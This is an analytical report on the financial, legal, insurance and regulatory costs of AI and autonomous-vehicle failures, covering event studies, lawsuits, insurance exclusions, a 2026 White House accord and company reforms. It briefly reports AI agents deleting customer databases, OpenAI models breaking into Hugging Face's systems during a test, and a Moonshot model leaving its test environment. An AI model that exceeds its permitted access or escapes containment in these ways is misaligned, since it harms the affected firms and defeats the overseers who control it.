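The sum of the abnormal returns, −2.5%, is the estimated effect of the mistake. If the company was worth $40 billion, its shareholders lost about $1 billion. The sum includes the day before the news because information can leak, and the day after because some investors react late.

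One company's result proves little. A share that typically moves 2% a day for unrelated reasons will typically move about 3.5% over three days, so a 2.5% fall over those three days could easily be chance. Researchers therefore average the results of many companies.

A benchmark that includes a company's rivals can also exaggerate its abnormal loss, because the rivals may gain from its bad news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, which announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020. Intel's shares fell sharply, while those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have pushed up an index of chip makers that included it, making Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal loss look too large.

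### Two studies of AI failures

The most direct evidence comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), a study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, which found that the failures lowered the companies' value. Share prices fell more at small firms than at large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, in that order.

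That ranking is discouraging for anyone who hopes investors will make AI safer. An inaccurate product disappoints paying customers, while an unfair or unsafe one often harms other people, as Grok's images did. But the ranking is based on only 120 failures of four types, or about 30 of each on average, so more data could change the order.

A large firm can have more reason to spend on safety than a small firm that loses a larger share of its value. In the safety-budget model, the dollar loss determines how much prevention is worth buying. A firm worth $500 million that loses 4% of its value loses $20 million, while a firm worth $200 billion that loses 0.5% loses $1 billion.

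Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far bigger effect, an average loss of 21.04%, but it is based on only five US firms. With so few firms, one very large loss can account for most of the average. A fall of about three-quarters, like Knight Capital's, would add 15 points by itself. If the other four firms each lost 7.5%, the average would be 21%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 58% to a gain of about 16%.

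Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms. The incidents may have caused these problems, or firms already in trouble may have been more careless with their systems. After an incident, share prices across the rest of the financial industry fell by an average of 0.13% over three days. This is less than the fall after ordinary AI news in Europe. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI announcements by large listed firms and found an average return of −0.176% over three days. A small fall after an AI failure may therefore partly reflect doubts about AI spending in general.

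### What cyberattacks show about small effects

Researchers have run event studies of cyberattacks since 2003, and they have many more cases to study than there are for AI failures. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, used 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed firms between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over three days. The average firm in the sample was worth $206 billion, so they put the average loss at $309 million on the day and $619 million over three days.

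The average was −0.39% over 11 days and −0.19% over 21 days, and either figure could be due to chance. Share prices may have recovered, or two or three weeks of unrelated news may have hidden a small effect.

The three-day result is fragile. Individual firms' abnormal returns ranged from −28% to 33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8%. Dividing 3.8% by the square root of the number of reports, 776, gives a standard error of about 0.14%, so the average of −0.30% is about 2.2 standard errors below zero, just past the usual threshold of two. But this calculation is valid only if the returns after different reports are uncorrelated. If their average correlation were only 0.001, the standard error would grow by a third, and the average would be less than two standard errors below zero.

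*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) corrects for this problem over the same years. Firms that suffer attacks tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together, and an attack on one firm may move the whole market. Share prices also swing more widely after such news than in the calm period researchers use as a baseline. Before these corrections, losses averaged 0.89%, which appeared highly significant, and totaled $277 billion over the period. After them, the average could no longer be distinguished from zero.

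The corrected result doesn't show that investors ignore attacks. Maréchal and colleagues' estimate of the average loss is about three times as large as Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's, but their smaller sample made a loss harder to detect. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a sample of 119 firms.

Two kinds of attack did stand out. Data breaches cost firms an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and attacks on health companies cost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues tested many categories, so some were likely to stand out by chance. The result for data breaches is more believable because Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou also found, in 2003, that share prices fell significantly only when attackers reached confidential data. An AI agent that leaks customers' records might therefore cost its owner more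 than one that stops working.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also found that a firm's first attack cost it more than later ones, perhaps because firms reform after the first or because investors have already lowered their expectations. If the second explanation is right, a developer with a bad record has less to lose from its next failure. Firms with stronger data protection lost more when attackers got in, which fits Klein and Leffler's idea that a good reputation works like a deposit the firm forfeits if it fails its customers. A developer that markets itself as safe may therefore have more to lose from a failure.

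### Alphabet's two bad days

On 8 February 2023 Reuters reported a mistake in a Google advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard. In the advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken one in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 7% that day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 fell by only about 1%, so the general fall in the market explains only a small part of the loss.

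The mistake harmed nobody and cost almost nothing to correct, so investors must have been lowering their forecasts of Google's future profits. They had reasons to do so besides the mistake. Microsoft had presented its Bing chatbot the day before, and a Google presentation in Paris on 8 February disappointed many analysts. Daily share prices are too coarse to separate the effect of the presentation from that of the mistake.

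Microsoft's shares hardly moved on 8 February. If investors had expected the $100 billion to pass from Google to Microsoft, then worth about $2 trillion, Microsoft's shares should have risen about 5%. Investors may have expected competition to make search less profitable for both companies. Alphabet had also risen by more than 4% on 7 February, so over half of the next day's fall only reversed that gain. Alphabet lost another 4% on 9 February, but by mid-May, after Google had shown new AI products, its shares were above their price before the mistake.

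The second fall came days after investors learned of the failure. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday 22 February 2024, after the chatbot drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Alphabet's shares held steady that week, then fell more than 4% on the Monday, a loss of over $70 billion. By then some commentators were asking whether Google's managers could compete in AI at all, which is a more plausible reason for a loss of that size than the pictures themselves. Three weeks later, news that Apple might use Gemini in the iPhone lifted the shares above their price before the fall.

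Alphabet's managers could have taken these falls as a reason to test products for longer, if they thought investors were punishing carelessness. But if they thought investors were afraid that Google was falling behind, they had a reason to release better products sooner, which more testing would have made harder.

### Private investors

The leading AI developers long raised money privately, so they had no daily share price to study. The best available method is to compare a price discussed before a failure with the price investors paid afterwards. In early August 2025 the press reported talks about a sale of OpenAI employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI later that month, and the sale closed in October at the same valuation. Replit's valuation also held after its agent deleted Lemkin's database, and xAI still raised money during the scandal over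 Grok's images.

A valuation is only one term of a deal. A worried investor can accept the same price per share but demand to be repaid first if the company fails, and companies seldom publish such terms. There is also no public record of investors who decline to take part. Private investors can still stop funding a company, as they did with Character.AI after the lawsuits against it.

Lenders' terms are easier to observe. Maréchal and colleagues describe a study by Andreadis and others of American local governments, which borrow by selling bonds. When the number of cyberattacks reported in a county's news rose by 1%, the interest rate on new bonds rose by 0.037 to 0.059 percentage points. On a $100 million bond, that adds $37,000 to $59,000 a year in interest.

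Another study, by Jensen and Paine, found no immediate change in local governments' bond yields after ransomware attacks. Over the next two years, yields gradually fell while the governments spent more on information technology. Jensen and Paine believe that this spending reduced the risk of another attack and that lenders rewarded it. If so, this is a rare case of investors rewarding prevention. But lenders to a town care mainly about being repaid, while investors in an AI start-up hope for enormous growth.

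Growth also seems to matter more than AI failures to people who bet on Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that its value fell by about 4% on news that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45%. He attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked, a strong rival product, problems with data retention and possibly a summer lull. He does not list Anthropic's disclosures about its agents that summer as a cause.

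### What Anthropic told investors

US law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks before selling them shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 contains 69,800 words of such warnings and Meta's contains 15,600. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which would make safety incidents and damage to its reputation more likely.

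Anthropic could also suffer for other companies' mistakes. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This gives Anthropic a reason to want stricter rules for its rivals.

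According to Anthropic's S-1 filing, a company can harm its reputation by being too strict as well as too careless. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the filing's warning that the dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The same dispute had sharply increased consumer downloads of Claude. But Anthropic depends on a few large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, so caution by one of them could cost it more than anger among many individual users.

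These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers consider likely. A company that lists a risk is harder to sue if the risk comes true, so its lawyers have a strong incentive to list too many. According to Johannesson and colleagues, large American companies mentioned AI about 700% more in their annual reports for 2024 than for 2019, and by 2024 most of the discussion was in the risk sections.

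Anthropic shareholders who object to a failure will have little power except to sell their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that an independent trust will generally choose most of the directors. This protects managers who spend too little on safety as much as those who spend more than shareholders would like.

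### Are the losses large enough to change a safety budget?

The table gives rough estimates from the safety-budget model, with real losses in place of the invented ones. It keeps the model's invented odds, a one-in-five yearly chance of a public failure that halves with roughly every $14 million spent on safety. The smallest loss is a direct cost to the firm, taken from Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which Maréchal and colleagues cite. The others are falls in market value.

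| Loss | Size | Best yearly safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Median direct cost of a cyber incident | $170,000 | zero |
| Median fall after a cyber incident (Maréchal and colleagues) | $123 million | about $4 million |
| Average three-day fall after a cyberattack report (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali) | $619 million | about $36 million |
| Average fall after a data breach (Maréchal and colleagues) | $1.9 billion | about $59 million |
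| Alphabet's fall on 8 February 2023 | about $100 billion | about $138 million |

The amounts lost in the middle of the table would be enough to pay for more testers and a second person to check risky changes, but not for a long delay. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If holding back a model for a month cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million in sales, nearly eight times the $36 million in the table.

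The table probably overstates the incentive, because a fall in the share price takes no cash from the company. If the price recovers within weeks, a firm that isn't selling shares can wait. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could have waited for some time. But it had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power and may need investors' money for years. A company that sells $50 billion of new shares raises $500 million less for every 1% that a scandal takes off the price, so a fall in the price harms a developer most shortly before it sells shares.

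## Do courts, insurers and regulators make failures expensive?

Courts have made a few failures of automated systems expensive, but the sums are small next to the revenue of the largest companies. Insurers began excluding AI from ordinary business policies before most of the well-known agent failures. Governments reacted within months to the agent incidents of summer 2026, but by early December the results were mostly voluntary promises, inquiries and bills that Congress had not passed.

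### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

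In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The $243 million verdict is slightly less than a day's revenue for Tesla, which took in about $95 billion in 2025, or $260 million a day. It is about 6% of that year's profit of roughly $3.8 billion. In the safety-budget model, a firm that expected every public failure to cost $243 million would spend about $18 million a year on safety. If it expected only one failure in ten to end in such a verdict, and the rest to cost nothing, it would spend nothing. The delay weakens the incentive further, because at an interest rate of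 10%, $243 million due seven years after a crash is worth only about $125 million on the day of the crash.

The verdict may have cost Tesla more through other cases. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the original case for $60 million. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*). In September it settled another over a fatal crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial over Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A Chinese report, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026), puts all the claims against Tesla over the two systems at up to $14.5 billion, about 15% of a year's revenue, but plaintiffs rarely get everything they ask for.

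Tesla was already settling cases before the verdict, including one in 2024 over the March 2018 death in California. The verdict probably made settlements more expensive, but outsiders can't check because the terms are secret. That secrecy also keeps insurers and other developers from learning how much such a crash costs.

Tesla's appeal could change carmakers' incentives. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce wants the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). If the court agrees, a carmaker could defend itself by showing that its system was no worse than its rivals', and would gain less from making it safer than theirs. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive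 Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would cut the total to about $170 million.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

Character.AI and Google, which had hired the app's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with the Florida mother and several other families on undisclosed terms. A verdict as large as Tesla's $243 million would have equalled nearly four years of Character.AI's revenue, even at its best monthly rate of $5.3 million. The app sold for just over $32 million in the bankruptcy auction, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the other creditors, so a verdict that large would deter a company this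 small no more than a $50 million one.

OpenAI can afford to fight the lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths and other harm. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together 13 lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of harming users' mental health and pushing some to suicide, so that one court can handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). They include the case brought by Adam Raine's parents. In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

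Causation will be hard to prove. In response to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). If that defence works, developers will have a reason to build safeguards that leave a record, even if other safeguards would help users more.

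Plaintiffs keep filing new suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

If all 13 coordinated cases ended in verdicts as large as Tesla's, OpenAI would owe about $3.2 billion. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even that unlikely result would cost it about a month's revenue. The suits may put more pressure on the company by letting plaintiffs demand internal documents. A document showing that managers ignored a warning could bring punitive damages and bad publicity.

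Lawsuits over deaths are more likely to end in large verdicts than lawsuits over deleted databases. Software contracts usually limit what a supplier owes its customers, so a company like PocketOS could probably recover little from the makers of its agent. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of, so a contract of that kind would not stop it from suing.

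### How insurance could charge for risk in advance

An insurer can make carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong. Suppose that a start-up's agent could do $200 million of damage, but the start-up would go bankrupt after losing $80 million. In the safety-budget model it spends nothing on safety, because it can't lose more than $80 million. Now suppose that its customers insist on full insurance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, the yearly premium is the chance of a failure times the damage:

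0.2 × $200 million = $40 million

If the start-up spends about $14 million on safety, the chance of a failure halves and its premium falls to $20 million. The start-up saves a net $6 million or so a year, which gives it a reason to take into account damage that it could never have paid for.

Insurance premiums reward safety only if the insurer can tell how safe the agent is. An insurer that can't will charge careful and careless firms the same, so safety work won't lower a firm's premium. Because the insurer pays for accidents, buying insurance can then make the firm less careful.

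An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from an insurance policy. The policyholder then bears the whole risk of that loss, so a developer that loses its cover has more reason to prevent accidents. But most of the policies that now exclude AI belong to ordinary businesses that use it.

### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and then sold separate cyber policies.

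In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 ISO, which writes the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, released optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The first excludes coverage for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, the second excludes only claims such as defamation, and the third applies to harm from a company's products or finished work. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can produce text, images or code, so it includes coding agents.

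By November, similar exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). But most insurers still had no wording on AI in their policies in September, according to Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

ISO's forms came out three months before the PocketOS deletion and six months before the summer disclosures, so those agent failures did not prompt them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were reacting to "the explosion of AI". Lyons gives an example of what insurers fear: a faulty AI inspection system passes an entire production run, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. Insurers have few past losses to help them price that risk.

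The exclusions do little to reward developers of safer models. An engineering firm with such a clause bears the same uninsured risk whether its AI comes from the most careful developer or the least careful. The firm can stop using AI, accept the risk or buy extra cover, so the clause affects adoption more than safety. Even the effect on adoption is probably small so far, because most policyholders haven't checked whether they have AI cover, according to Lucas. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), though Marsh makes money by arranging cover.

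A few firms sell insurance that depends on testing. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 and assesses a customer's model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded the same year, audits agents against its own safety standard. Harbor, in San Francisco, wants to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the compensation in the Tesla verdict, excluding punitive damages, so a firm like Harbor would need backing from larger insurers to cover a serious accident.

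### What governments did after the summer of 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company promised internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

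The incidents seem to have shaped the agreement's wording. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that language with the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But at a G7 meeting before July, AI executives had proposed a shared system for setting standards (Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026)), and the administration had already committed to voluntary measures (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). So some agreement of this kind might well have followed without the incidents.

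The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

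The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 2024 EU law had set that date, so it was a coincidence that the powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In response to the incidents, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by October how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law.

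If Anthropic earned $17.0 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% fine could reach about $2 billion. In the safety-budget model, a loss of that size justifies spending about $60 million a year on safety. However, the 3% applies to the previous year's turnover, so a company that had since tripled its revenue would owe at most 1% of its current revenue. Restrictions on sales could cost a company far more than the fine.

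Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. That provision closely fits the summer incidents, which suggests a link, but concern about uncontrolled models predates them. None of the three proposals was law on 4 December.

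### Who bears the cost

| Measure | Who bears the cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict or settlement | The company sued | Often years after the failure |
| Ban on a service, such as Waymo's freeway ban | The company that failed | Within days |
| EU fine or sales restriction | The company that broke the rules | After an investigation |
| Insurance priced by testing | Each insured company, according to its risk | Before a failure |
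| Exclusion of generative AI | Every policyholder with the clause that uses it | Before and after a failure |
| White House accord | All six signatories | Before a failure |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Every developer of advanced models | Before release |
| Liability under the SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The developer whose model did the harm | After a failure |

A company has a direct reason to be safer than its rivals when it alone bears the cost of its failures. A cost imposed on every company doesn't provide that reason, but it can stop a careless company from gaining an advantage by skipping precautions, which is why many trading firms wanted common rules. The accord gives Google and Nvidia the same duties as the three companies that had disclosed incidents, but its coverage is incomplete because Moonshot, the Chinese developer whose model also left its test environment, did not sign.

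### Do institutions also react to headlines?

Officials, lawyers and jurors read the same news as the public, so institutions may not correct the public's mistakes. The Commission questioned two companies that had reported their own incidents, and it had less reason to question a developer whose models did the same things unnoticed. Lawyers look for cases with a sympathetic victim and a defendant who can pay, so a dangerous weakness that has not yet hurt anyone produces no lawsuit.

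Some responses did more than react to publicized failures. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which none of the summer incidents involved. Insurers acted on a danger that had produced few losses, but they withdrew cover rather than looking for safer products. As with nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, inspectors with access to a company may find problems that the public never hears about. The accord's auditors could do this, but only if the companies let them see enough.

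Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to decide how much oversight they get. Basu gives the headline terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Londono is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about advanced AI unanswered. King and Lenox's conclusion about self-regulation in the chemical industry supports Wheeler's objection.

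Voluntary promises can also lose government backing when an administration changes. Fifteen leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Biden built an executive order on those commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. The companies could still choose to keep their commitments.

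According to the new accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Until then, a company that breaks its commitments risks mainly embarrassment, though the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception. A developer that expects the administration to lose interest could hire an auditor by the deadline and assign it little work.

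## Do developers respond with safety work or with publicity?

Developers usually change something after a public failure, and some of the changes have made their products safer. After the death in Tempe, for example, Uber's test cars drove more slowly and braked sooner. But outsiders can rarely measure how much such changes reduce risk. The largest shift of staff towards security that Anthropic has described came months before it disclosed its failures of 2026, so it was not a reaction to that disclosure.

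### Four questions about a company's response

Four questions help to tell safety work from publicity:

- Did the risk fall, according to someone other than the company?
- Did the change cost the company money or delay a product?
- Did the change last after the news coverage ended?
- Could an outsider check that the company made it?

The question about risk matters most, but it is the hardest to answer because serious failures are rare. Suppose a company's cars cause an average of one death per ten million miles. Even if its reforms don't make the cars safer, the company has a 37% chance of driving the next ten million miles without a death, and it could then credit the reforms.

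The cost of a change is better evidence of a company's motives than of whether the change works. A company that only wants to look responsible will choose something cheap, but cheap changes can also work well. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions probably cost little, and having a second person check one installation could have saved Knight Capital. An advertising campaign can cost millions without making anything safer.

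### What practitioners told researchers

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had led their employers to take "responsible AI" more seriously. They used the term to mean fairness, ethics and bias, so the study does not cover car crashes or agents that delete databases.

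All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said that having a list of other companies' public failures helped them persuade colleagues. One called this "the most effective thing". A failure can therefore lead to more safety work at a company that wasn't involved and lost no customers. In the safety-budget model, news of the failure raises managers' estimate of how likely a failure is or how much it would cost.

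Seven participants said that news of other companies mistreating or cutting their responsible-AI teams gave their own employer a reason to stand out. But a participant from a large entertainment company said that firms competing to look responsible "don't have to do much", because nobody agrees on what would be enough, which is close to the ethics-washing argument. That participant and another also said that gestures made for show can lead to real work later.

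The interviews took place during the first rush to build products like ChatGPT. Most participants said the new models had made people more aware of the harm AI can do. But in many cases, excitement about the technology grew faster than concern. One participant said that the boom "mostly pushed the innovation impulse" and that responsible AI gained less momentum than the business did.

Even when managers agreed to delay a launch, they might not insist on a result. One participant's team persuaded product teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks, during which they had to show that they were working on fairness. The product teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. Wang and colleagues point out that effort is not enough for people whom the product still treats unfairly.

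The four questions can also mislead, because a company may do real work and keep quiet about it. One participant's employer feared that journalists would criticise its efforts, so it avoided any change the public could see. An outsider would wrongly conclude that it was doing nothing.

The participants were not typical employees. Wang and colleagues found them through personal contacts, social media and referrals, and two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. Only four participants were managers or executives. The participants' accounts are good evidence about which arguments people use inside companies, but weaker evidence about how much money companies spent as a result.

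### Uber after the death in Tempe

The crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes Uber's reforms in unusual detail. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her first a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

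The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid violent stops for false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

The table shows what had changed when Uber returned to public roads in December 2018.

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
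|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Emergency braking | Delayed by one second, and not used at full strength if a crash was unavoidable | Immediate, and also used to soften a crash |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No assumption that they might cross | Software considers that they might cross |
| Volvo's own automatic braking | Off while the car drove itself | On |
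| Supervision of the safety driver | Occasional checks of recordings | Camera sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |

These changes slowed Uber down and cost it money. It had tested in five places before the crash, but afterwards it tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It also went back to having two people in each car. It had cut this to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the investigators concluded that Uber's managers rarely checked what safety drivers were doing, and that removing the second person made this worse.

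Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine, but it kept relying on occasional checks until the death led it to change how it supervised drivers.

Some of the evidence that the risk fell comes from Uber, which simulated the crash with its newer software and found that the car would have recognised Herzberg about 88 metres away and braked in time. But Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the simulation is little evidence of how the software would handle a different crash. The lower speed is stronger evidence, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

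It's harder to say whether the reforms lasted. Uber set up a separate safety department and began introducing a safety management system, a method from aviation for finding and controlling risks throughout an organisation. In May 2019 it expected this to take four to five years, but it gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, well before the work was due to finish. The one-mile loop could not have been permanent either, because a taxi business has to cover a larger area.

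Outsiders could check much of this because the death led to a federal investigation. Investigators received the car's data, met Uber's staff and told them about safety problems during the investigation. A company whose agent deletes a customer's database usually faces no such investigation.

### Cruise's shorter recovery

Cruise also changed its software and its management after the San Francisco crash of October 2023. In November it recalled all 950 of its driverless cars to change the software that had made one of them try to pull over while a woman was underneath it. It published a law firm's report on how it had handled the crash, and it hired a chief safety officer early in 2024.

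But California had suspended the service, so Cruise had to satisfy officials before it could earn anything there. The case doesn't show what Cruise would have done if it had faced only bad publicity. The cars also never returned to driverless passenger service, so no accident record shows whether the reforms worked.

### Limits on chatbots

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to those it judged to be under 18. It also reported that, in its own automated test, a new version of its model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The test did not measure whether fewer users came to harm.

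OpenAI meant its restrictions on adults to be temporary. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax them because it had reduced the serious mental-health risks. Age checks make this easier, because a company that can identify children can protect them without restricting adults. Age checks can therefore be real safety work and also good for business.

Character.AI gave up more when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, which were the main reason to use its app. A reporter could test the ban by opening an account as a 15-year-old, but it would be much harder to find out how many teenagers the app still treated as adults. The app's new owner can now decide whether to keep the ban.

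xAI's first response to the scandal over Grok's sexualised images could even have made it money, because X limited the image tool there to paying users. Days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot and still got sexualised images from most of their requests, although Grok's public account on X was posting far fewer.

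The Reuters test is a simple example of an outside check. Anyone can ask a public chatbot for a forbidden picture, so a company that announces a weak restriction can expect journalists to expose it. Outsiders cannot check a company's training methods or internal tests this way, which were central to the failures of summer 2026.

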